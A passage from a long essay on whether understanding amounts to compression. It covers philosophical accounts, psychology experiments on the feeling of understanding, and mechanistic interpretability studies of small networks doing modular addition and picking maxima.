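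Queloz and Beckmann call Newton's kind of understanding elegant. They contrast it with opaque understanding, which combines accurate prediction with a model too complicated for anyone to memorise, display or teach. They put large climate models and many neural networks in this second category. Queloz and Beckmann see little reason to expect a handful of principles inside a network, because engineers train it for accuracy and it doesn't have to earn anyone's trust in conversation or teach what it has learned.

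The social explanation is plausible, but Queloz and Beckmann support it by reasoning about what the concept is for, and they give no evidence that favours it over simpler explanations. Wilkenfeld, for example, argues for keeping descriptions short because memory is limited and complicated models tend to fit noise, and both reasons would apply even to someone who never shared what they knew. An experiment might distinguish the explanations by comparing people who expect to teach what they are learning with people who learn equally well for their own use. If the social explanation is right, those who expect to teach should end up with fewer and more general principles.

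### Five hard cases

A zip program shortens a text without understanding what it is about. Wilkenfeld can exclude this case because his definition applies only to people, and no person would store a proof as a pattern of recurring symbol strings. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the program finds repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codes, which amounts to predicting what comes next. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used a standard file compressor to generate new data, though the results were noisy. So the program exploits real structure, but only in the sequence of symbols.

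Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand and fits it into a much thinner book. She has found regularities in Brahe's notation, whereas Kepler found regularities in the planets. Her method may work for other texts that use the same notation, but she can't use it to predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that we have to ask which structure made the compression possible, as well as whether someone has compressed the data.

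The stenographer is a harder case for Wilkenfeld than the zip file because she is a person. Suppose she memorises her shorthand version and someone else memorises the original. Both can supply the same positions, but she uses a shorter description, so by Wilkenfeld's definition she seems to understand the planets better. He admits that remembering a quick rule for a run of similar symbols doesn't improve anyone's understanding of a proof, though he says the kinds of compression people find useful nearly always improve understanding. That may be generally true, but it doesn't explain why the shorthand is an exception.

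The Sheffer stroke shows that compression can make a system harder to understand. Logicians normally use several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". A single connective can replace them all. It is written A ↑ B and means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). "A if and only if B" can be written as (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)). Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that one axiom in this notation is enough for all of propositional logic. Paul Humphreys used the example against the unificationists in 1993, because the system is completely unified but almost impossible to think in.

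Wilkenfeld answers that most people memorise the stroke system by rote, so they haven't compressed anything. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the system slightly shortens L(M), the list of connectives, but lengthens L(D|M) much more, because every ordinary inference gets longer. They add that discovering that one connective is enough is a real advance for someone who wants to understand logic itself rather than reason about the weather.

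Their answer works only if the user has to write out all the strokes. She could instead define "or", "and" and "if" once, in a few dozen symbols, and write her inferences as before. The total length would then be nearly the same as in the ordinary system, yet the stroke system is hard to use until she puts the familiar connectives back. The length of a description doesn't measure how much work it takes to use.

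Tacit skill raises the opposite worry, that there may be understanding without compression. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom resists rules, and a chess grandmaster often can't say why a position looks bad. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a person can have a mental model without being able to put it into words. A wise person knows what to do in a new quarrel without having stored every quarrel she ever witnessed, so she must have kept something more general. Queloz and Beckmann would presumably say that the zookeeper understands the wolf classifier, because she can predict it even though she can't explain her predictions. Her success with new pictures makes this a reasonable inference, but nobody has measured how many bits such a person uses, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present.

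Finally, some understanding seems to involve nothing to compress. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that a meeting ran long, she understands why he came home late. That is one fact, and she may have no broader theory from which to derive others. Wilkenfeld grants that she has some understanding but points out that his spouse has more, because his spouse has sat through such meetings and can work out what probably held things up and how he felt.

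This explains why the spouse understands more, but not what the daughter's own understanding is. If she can infer nothing from what he told her, she is like the journalist who could only repeat that the classifier relies on snow. More likely, she has a small model of how being kept in one place makes people late for another. With that model, she could also say that he would have been on time if the meeting had ended early. She then meets Grimm's standard, and also Queloz and Beckmann's if such a small model counts, even though it saves her very few bits.

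### What the number of bits leaves out

Because the length of a description depends on the language, Brahe's entire catalogue costs one letter in a language where B stands for it. Mathematicians have a partial answer to this. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c, roughly the length of a program that translates from V to U, such that for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

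If the data are a billion bits long and the translator is ten thousand bits long, the choice of language hardly matters. Wilkenfeld relies on this when he says that the choice makes little difference as long as the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough.

But the explanations people give each other are much shorter than that, and c may well be larger than the explanation. An ophthalmologist may need three words for what would take a layperson a page. To compare how well two people understand something by counting bits, one would first have to decide which concepts they can use without adding to the count, and MDL has no rule for deciding this.

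The length of a description also doesn't measure how long it takes to use. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine whether White can force a win from any position. They are therefore a very short description of perfect play, but nobody can work out perfect play from them because there are far too many possible games. A beginner who has just learned the rules has a shorter description of the game than a grandmaster, who also knows thousands of patterns, but the beginner understands chess much less.

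The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure for this in the 1980s, called logical depth. The logical depth of a string is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to print it, starting from a program close to the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program does little more than copy it out. Bennett's example of something deeper is a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets over a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation.

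So a longer description can serve a person better than a short one. Morales Carbonell (2023) makes this point in *Compressing Graphs*, where he treats what a person understands as a network of linked items that she can store in more or less compressed form. The best form depends on the task. Wilkenfeld's definition is compatible with this because it includes the process that unpacks the representation, and a beginner at chess has no process that gets from the rules to good moves. But the definition doesn't specify how fast the process must be. De Regt's requirement of intelligibility does address speed, because a person who has to wait for the full calculation doesn't meet it.

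### Networks that compress what they learn

The discussion so far has been about people's understanding, but Freeborn (2026) asks in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* whether a trained network can itself understand its target domain. People may understand a network that understands nothing, such as the wolf classifier, or fail to understand one that captures its domain very well.

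Freeborn says a system understands a property of a domain if it meets four conditions. It contains an adequate model of part of the domain. The model keeps track of the property without merely memorising examples. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model to the domain. Examples include the steps that turn a scene into pixel values and an output number into a label. Finally, the system can use the model to derive at least approximate predictions. He leaves out consciousness and language so that the account can apply to machines.

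Freeborn proposes testing whether a system has merely memorised its data by changing features that should make no difference and checking whether the predictions stay the same. He also looks at how the length of the system's effective description grows with the number of examples. A lookup table's description grows in proportion to that number, as with the 1,000 zeros and ones.

Compression is necessary for understanding on this account, but it isn't sufficient, because a system can pick up the wrong regularity. Suppose the wolf classifier has a million photographs to label, half of wolves in snow and half of huskies on grass. Listing the labels would take a million bits, and the rule "snow means wolf" would save nearly all of them. But the rule fails on a photograph of a wolf on grass, even though the animal is the same. Queloz and Beckmann's question about the stenographer leads to the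 same conclusion, that the rule compresses the photographer's choices and provides no information about wolves.

Freeborn trained several small networks, including two on Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the recorded positions and filled in those between them, but it gave no way to read off the shape of the orbit. Freeborn built Kepler's assumptions into the second, including an elliptical orbit around the Sun, so that it only had to find the numbers. It arrived at an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn admits that this system didn't discover the ellipse. Finding a short description may therefore depend heavily on a person having chosen the right family of models beforehand.

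In another experiment, no one gave the network the rule. It had to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn trained it on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but still did badly on the rest, as one would expect of a lookup table. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to near perfection, a phenomenon called grokking. A mathematical analysis of the network's scores then showed the kind of compact pattern that results when the answer depends only on the sum of the two numbers.

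By Freeborn's standards, the network moved from memorising to understanding, but it had the same number of weights before and after. A network may come to compress its domain without becoming any easier to interpret. Someone still has to find the short description that its weights now allow.

Freeborn suspects that most networks, unlike this one, typically have what he calls fractured understanding, many pieces that each work for some inputs and don't follow from common principles. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) explains that a network can fit its data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and once the predictions are good enough there is little pressure to replace it. Unification typically happens only where the domain has a regularity to discover and something in the training strongly favours simple solutions. The addition network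 met both conditions, since addition follows a single rule and Freeborn's training method penalised large weights.

This means that opaque networks vary more than Queloz and Beckmann's picture implies. A network can find a simple rule without anyone needing to teach or convince others, and engineers can encourage simplicity through how they train it. Where they haven't, or where the domain has no simple rule, there may be no single principle behind the network's behaviour. An accurate account of such a network would have to describe each patch and the inputs it handles.

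## Why does a short explanation feel like understanding, and can the feeling be trusted?

Someone could work through such a patch-by-patch account, get every detail right and still never feel that the network made sense, a feeling philosophers call the sense of understanding. The explanation "It goes by the snow" gives many people that feeling at once, although it leaves out the other light backgrounds that the wolf classifier responded to. So the less accurate account may well feel like the better one.

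### What the feeling may be for

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks people have a drive to find out what causes what. Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes the two feelings that go with this drive in her account, the curiosity ("hmm") that starts a search for an explanation and the pleasure ("aha") of finding one. In the book *Explanation and Cognition*, according to a review, she says that explanation is to theory formation as orgasm is to reproduction. Sex usually doesn't produce a child, but people who enjoy it tend to have more children. Similarly, someone who enjoys working out why things happen will learn a lot about the world, even if many of their explanations are wrong.

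The blogger at Cognition and Culture doubts Gopnik's further claim that children are little scientists, but the drive could exist even if they aren't. More importantly, Gopnik's theory doesn't explain why a short explanation should be more rewarding than a long one.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers a reason. He imagines an observer who stores everything she perceives and keeps looking for ways to store it in fewer bits. Whenever she finds one, she gets a reward in proportion to the bits saved:

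reward = L(D, old method) − L(D, new method)

where D is everything observed so far and L is its length in bits. Take the sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones in which each symbol usually repeats the one before. When the observer notices this, her cost falls from 1,000 bits to 520, counting the rule, and her reward is 480. She gets nothing more from the sequence until she finds another regularity in it. Schmidhuber adds that she will learn to seek out whatever promises further savings. She will be bored in a dark room, where there is nothing left to compress, and just as bored in front of a screen of random noise, which she can't compress at all.

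On this theory, the feeling reflects a change in what someone understands, not how much she understands. A physicist who has used Newton's laws for thirty years gets no thrill from them, while a student who has just seen how they work may feel a strong one. This fits de Regt's view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

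The theory also shows how the feeling could mislead. It rewards observers for compressing data they already have, and Schmidhuber simply assumes that a better account of the past can only help to predict the future. The stenographer who found a shorthand for Brahe's catalogue would have earned a large reward without learning anything about planets. Schmidhuber supports the theory mainly by showing how many familiar experiences it fits, from curiosity to jokes, and by pointing to artificial agents that work on similar principles. The idea is suggestive, but it still needs measurements in people.

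### Short rules are easier to learn

Psychologists have tested a closely related question, whether people learn compact rules more easily. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, showed 215 people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the size, shape and shading of the nucleus. Each feature had two possible values. The members of an invented species appeared in the upper half of a screen, and all the other possible amoebas in the lower half. Participants studied the screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted every amoeba from memory, one at a time.

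Feldman counted how many feature terms the shortest logical formula for each species needs. Suppose there are three features, and the species has these four members:

- small round light
- small round dark
- small oval light
- small oval dark

The full list takes 12 terms, but the formula "small" takes one. Now suppose the members are small round light, small oval dark, large round dark and large oval light. The shortest formula takes ten terms: "small and ((round and light) or (oval and dark)), or large and ((round and dark) or (oval and light))".

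With three features and four members, there are six kinds of species, and their shortest formulas have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 terms. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found in 1961 that people learn the first kind most easily, then the second, then the middle three about equally well, and the last least easily. Nobody had noticed that this order matches the lengths exactly. Feldman extended the test to 41 kinds of species and found that people made more mistakes as the formula got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups, though this doesn't change the length of the formula. Together, length and this second effect explained about half of the variation in performance.

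This is a strong result for such a simple measure, but it leaves the other half unexplained. The measure also depends on the language used to state the rule. The ten-term species consists of the amoebas with an even number of the features "large", "oval" and "dark", so its rule is short for anyone who thinks of counting. Participants also sorted only amoebas they had just seen, so the experiment tested what people can keep in mind, not whether they feel they understand it.

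In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) calls the result important but asks how far it extends beyond logical rules of this kind. Fass and Feldman (2002) gave a partial answer in *Categorization Under Complexity* by testing regular and irregular categories that vary along two dimensions. Minimum description length gave a good account of how well people learned these categories too.

### How much people will pay for simplicity

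In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to act as doctors treating an alien named Treda, who had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

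They may just have thought one disease likelier than two. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how common each disease was among the 750 aliens on the planet. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, the chances are

one disease: 50/750 ≈ 0.067

both of the others: 268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.133

so the explanation with two diseases is twice as probable. As a group, though, the students chose as if they had started out believing the simple explanation four times as likely as the complex one:

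odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × P(one disease) / P(two diseases)

In this version the odds come to 4 × 1/2, or two to one in favour of the single disease. The two-disease explanation had to be about four times as probable before half the students would choose it. Even when it was ten times as probable, over a third still preferred the single disease. Excluding students who had apparently misread the question only lowers the factor from four to about three. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain much either, since 69% correctly solved a problem that required multiplying probabilities, and they were hardly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases.

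Preferring simple explanations can be sensible when someone lacks better information, because complicated explanations more easily fit accidents in the data. But the preference can also distort how people judge the evidence. In Lombrozo's next experiment, participants watched screens of aliens with and without each disease, chose an explanation and then estimated how common the diseases were. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. In a final experiment, people gave up the simple explanation when the figures were clearly against it.

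### When people want more causes

Outside such puzzles, people often prefer more complicated explanations. Psychologists gave 90 American adults explanations of six facts, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted rural families and ethnic minorities. Another was that people were living longer and that rich couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two. Each participant saw only one of the three versions for each fact. Overall, 75 of the 90 rated the combined explanations higher than the single ones.

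Unlike Lombrozo's participants, these did not have to decide which causes were real. A longer list of causes makes the outcome seem more inevitable, and someone who takes each cause on trust loses nothing by adding another. Johnson, Valenti and Keil propose in *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts closely. Lim and Oppenheimer argue from four studies that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains.

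The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults favoured a single cause most strongly when the alternative was two causes for two separate effects, and less strongly when it was two causes that jointly produce one effect. In a third arrangement the preference reversed. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, find that people count only the unexplained causes, so a long chain of events that starts from one cause can still seem simple.

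People therefore don't automatically find a short explanation appealing. It appeals most when they expect a single cause, as many may when they ask why a classifier made a particular mistake. They might also stop at that cause because, as the researcher Vrantsidis says in Neuroscience News, people attend to causes that are present and overlook relevant ones that are absent. For example, someone looking at a husky in snow can see the snow but not that the training set lacked photographs of huskies in snow.

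### How the feeling misleads

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots dropped much less or not at all, which suggests that the participants weren't just being modest after a hard task. People seem to overrate their grasp of mechanisms in particular, perhaps because they mistake being able to see or work the parts for knowing how the parts produce the result.

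*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists may be subject to the same illusion. Trained networks can easily produce it, since an engineer can run a network, inspect every number in it and watch it work.

In a 2008 study, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, while others merely restated the finding in different words. Half of each kind also included a remark about the brain that added nothing to the argument. People without training in neuroscience found the restatements much more satisfying with the remark. So did students taking a neuroscience course, but experts did not. The remarks made the explanations longer, which may account for part of the effect. But if the feeling of understanding comes from saving bits, it is hard to explain why a longer explanation was more satisfying, unless readers believed that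 the remark connected the finding to something else they knew.

Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) produced the feeling artificially. They showed 300 participants claims with one word scrambled, such as a claim about the lightest metal with the letters of "lithium" out of order. Participants who solved the anagram rated the claim as truer, even if it was false. The effect was largest, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation, when they reported an "aha" moment. Solving the anagram revealed the scrambled word but gave them no evidence that the claim was true.

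### Is the feeling any evidence at all?

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout concluded that the feeling of understanding does not indicate a good explanation, although scientists and laypeople both treat it as if it does. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. In the wolf classifier experiment, 15 of the 27 students had not mentioned the background before they saw the explanations, though the classifier's mistake about the husky may seem obvious to a student who has just learned that it relies on snow.

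Stephen Grimm replied in 2009 that an explanation tends to feel right if it fits what a person already believes about how things work. If those beliefs are mostly accurate, the feeling will accompany right explanations more often than wrong ones. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people's sudden insights are usually correct.

One can put the disagreement as a question about a ratio:

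P(feeling | explanation is right) / P(feeling | explanation is wrong)

Suppose a mechanic has spent years forming theories about engines and then finding out whether the engine starts. She gets the feeling of understanding from eight in ten right explanations and two in ten wrong ones. A right explanation is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one to give her the feeling, so if she gave an explanation a 50% chance beforehand, she should give it 80% once it feels right. If someone new to neural networks gets the feeling from eight in ten explanations, whether they are right or wrong, then a 50% chance should stay at 50%.

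The biases Trout describes suggest that the ratio is often close to 1, but not that it always is. Grimm is right that it can be higher, but his condition is hard to meet for trained networks, because few people have an accurate picture of what happens inside them and few get the steady correction that a mechanic gets. Even Nick Cammarata, who has far more experience than most, has twice revised his interpretation of a single neuron.

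C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) implies that other people can deliberately lower the ratio. Nobody has time to investigate everything, and Nguyen argues that people use a feeling of clarity as the sign that they can stop. Anyone who can produce that feeling can end an inquiry early. A conspiracy theory does this by offering a ready explanation for each new event. Nguyen also worries about simple numerical scores, which let an institution rank people without anybody asking what the number leaves out. A company that wanted customers to stop asking how its model works could try the same with a tidy chart of supposed reasons.

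De Regt reads Trout as dismissing understanding as irrelevant to whether an explanation is good, and perhaps dangerous. He replies that understanding, as distinct from the feeling of understanding, matters to science because scientists need theories that are intelligible to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Friedman had made a related point against Hempel. Few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective just because it involves belief, which is a state of mind.

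De Regt's distinction holds up against Trout's criticism because a person can test whether a theory is intelligible to her without relying on her feelings. A theory that passes this test may still be false. For most people, an "aha" about a network is a good reason to test an explanation, but they shouldn't stop testing because of it.

### People who are shown explanations of AI models

Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people without a technical background. They used SHAP, a method that gives each input a contribution to a model's prediction, with the contributions adding up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants saw explanations of single predictions and had to work out how the model behaved in general. Their confidence that they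 understood the model fell when the researchers tested them, much as it had in the studies of zips and locks. They had assumed that explanations of a few predictions showed them how the whole model worked.

One possible way to avoid this is to show people the entire model and keep it simple, which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tried in a series of experiments. Their 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of a flat, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The versions gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they were shown. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict, so their model was interpretable by Lipton's standard of simulatability.

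Seeing the formula did not help participants use the model well. They followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did. When the model badly misjudged the price of an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them. That account is tentative, but the result is evidence against the idea that an explanation someone can follow will also show them where the model fails. A person may know exactly how a formula calculates a price and still forget to check whether the price makes sense.

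Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2023) gave 62 people short, exact and true descriptions, written as rules in a formal logic, that constrained how a robot could move in a game of capture the flag. The participants had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would stay safe and complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on sets that worked than on sets that didn't. They were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

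The rules determined the answer, but to find it, people had to imagine all the ways a robot could move without breaking the rules. A description can be short, like the rules of chess, and still leave the reader to work out most of what it implies. The experiment tested only one logic and one game, so other formats may do better. Even so, it is strong evidence against judging a specification by whether people say they understand it.

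Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, which spares readers the notation but can still make them overconfident. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The study tested explanations of answers, not explanations of how a network works. But someone who asks a language model to explain another network will get the same kind of fluent text, and can't judge whether it is correct by how convincing it sounds.

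A fairer test of such explanations would include some false ones and count how often readers reject them. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their 27 students only genuine explanations of the wolf classifier. The students might also have believed a false explanation, such as a picture that highlighted the animal's ears.

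## How short can a faithful account of a trained network be?

An explanation of a trained network is faithful if it describes what the network computes, and not only what it outputs. A false explanation may fool readers, but researchers can check it against the network's weights. The full list of weights is itself a faithful account, though a long one. For at least one network, researchers have found a faithful account that fits in a few paragraphs.

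### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It does the same sums as Freeborn's addition network, with remainders after division by 113. It has a layer of attention, which combines information from different places in the input, followed by a layer of 512 ordinary neurons, and over 200,000 weights in total.

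A clock does the same kind of addition with 12 in place of 113. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, you can turn both numbers into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. These add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

The network does this and then scores every possible answer. On the clock, it would subtract each candidate's angle from 420° and take the cosine of the result. The cosine is 1 for zero or a full turn and −1 for half a turn. The angle for 2 is 60°, which leaves 360°, so 2 scores 1. The candidate 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1, so the network would choose 2.

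Inside the network, each number is a pair of coordinates on a circle, a cosine and a sine. The network combines them by a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and a similar rule for sines. For inputs a and b, the score of a candidate c is then roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 would sit in order around one circle. The right answer would score 1 and each neighbour 0.998, so small errors could wipe out the difference. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each neighbour about −2.

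Nanda and colleagues found signs of these circles throughout the network. If the network treats numbers as points on circles, its weights and activations should rise and fall in regular waves as the input goes from 0 to 112. They do, and nearly all the waves that matter have one of the five frequencies. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

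They also replaced each of those 433 neurons with its formula. The error measure that training minimises rose by only 3%, and the network got just as many sums right. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly worsened performance, while removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%. On Strevens's view, this is the right kind of test, because it checks whether what the account leaves out makes a difference. Here the omitted parts did make a small difference, but only by adding to the error.

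The account also explained grokking, the late jump in accuracy on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at different stages of training with only the five frequencies. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data and developed steadily from there, but accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 9,400 passes, when the network was losing the answers it had memorised.

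### A second way to do the same sums

Other networks learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59 instead of 113. They found the clock method when the attention layer worked normally, and another method, which they call the pizza, when they made the layer give every input the same weight.

The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the point halfway between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line from 1 through the centre to 7. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint.

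The method fails for numbers that lie opposite each other. For example, 10 + 4 gives 2 and 11 + 5 gives 4, but both midpoints are at the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The score for each circle reflects this weakness:

|cos(πk(a − b) / 59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 59)

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the network with fixed attention, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output, while the clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy on the sums was only 32.8% with one circle but 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

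Both networks get every sum right, so testing their answers can't show which method each uses. Many networks use neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles. A short account of one network may therefore be wrong about another that learned the same task from the same data.

### Shorter proofs

To try to measure how much an account like this explains, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn it into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every input, but someone who understands the mechanism should be able to skip most of that work.

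They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copying whatever they attend to. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on this mechanism to different degrees. Three of them, averaged over the networks, compare as follows:

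| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| The division of the network into separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This is possible because if a network of this kind is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the rest. The third proof takes even less work, but its guarantee is much weaker.

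Understanding a network can also improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. The third proof uses the fact that some quantities in the network hardly vary, and its guarantee falls from 70% to 35% without it. The simplifications in the shorter proofs were more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and those networks tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

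This measure avoids one weakness of minimum description length (MDL). It defines the length of a proof as the number of steps needed to carry it out, so a brief explanation that takes a long time to unpack, like the rules of chess, doesn't score well.

The proofs that take little compute are weak mainly because of small errors with no known pattern. Suppose a bricklayer lays 100 bricks in a row, each up to a millimetre too long or too short. In the worst case, the row is 100 mm out. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over that range, the row is typically out by about 6 mm, because most of the errors cancel. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can show that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee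 worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

The same difficulty affects the addition networks. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the layer of 512 neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for networks that use the pizza method. The score the network must compute equals the area under a certain curve. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles roughly fill that area. From this account, Yip and colleagues could prove an upper bound on the relative error without running all the inputs. The bound was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. They attributed the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors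 offset one another.

The output of the main pizza network also fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Each neuron carried a weaker second wave, at twice its main frequency, which helps with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. So even for the best-studied task in the field, the short description of some networks left out an important part, the second wave.

### Adding up the surprises

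The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no pattern until someone points one out, and making the best estimate on that basis. Mathematicians think this way about the digits of π. They expect one in ten to be a zero, though nobody can prove it, because nobody has found a reason why it should be otherwise. Such an explanation can turn out to be wrong when someone finds a new pattern. But for the networks that pick the largest number, explanations of this kind gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

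To judge such explanations, ARC counts bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. The sum resembles the one in MDL.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It gives the answer "true" for all 256 combinations. Without any explanation, each answer could have gone either way, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Then someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three times out of four on random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, and the total falls to

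1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits

A final explanation uses the fact that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. The last gate therefore always receives a statement and its opposite, one of which must be true. Checking that all the gates match in this way takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

ARC knows that the circuit has no further pattern that could allow a lower total, because its researcher built the top half at random and copied it in negated form. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that training applied. If training picked out something as rare as one network in 2⁴⁰, it applied 40 bits of selection, and an explanation with a total of 40 bits leaves nothing unexplained. This defines "full understanding" exactly, although the number of bits training applied is not easy to measure.

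### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented networks with 8 to 1,408 weights for other researchers to try to explain. ARC has spent most of its time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest of the three that it discusses has ten weights and takes two numbers, so it only has to say which is smaller. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The multipliers a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four of the regions, it is enough that the right multiplier is the larger one. In the other two, the multipliers have to be almost equal. ARC's count is:

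- 14 bits to check the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits to check which multiplier is larger in four regions
- 22 bits to check that the multipliers agree to about one part in 2,048 in each of the other two

The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, and so considers the network fully understood.

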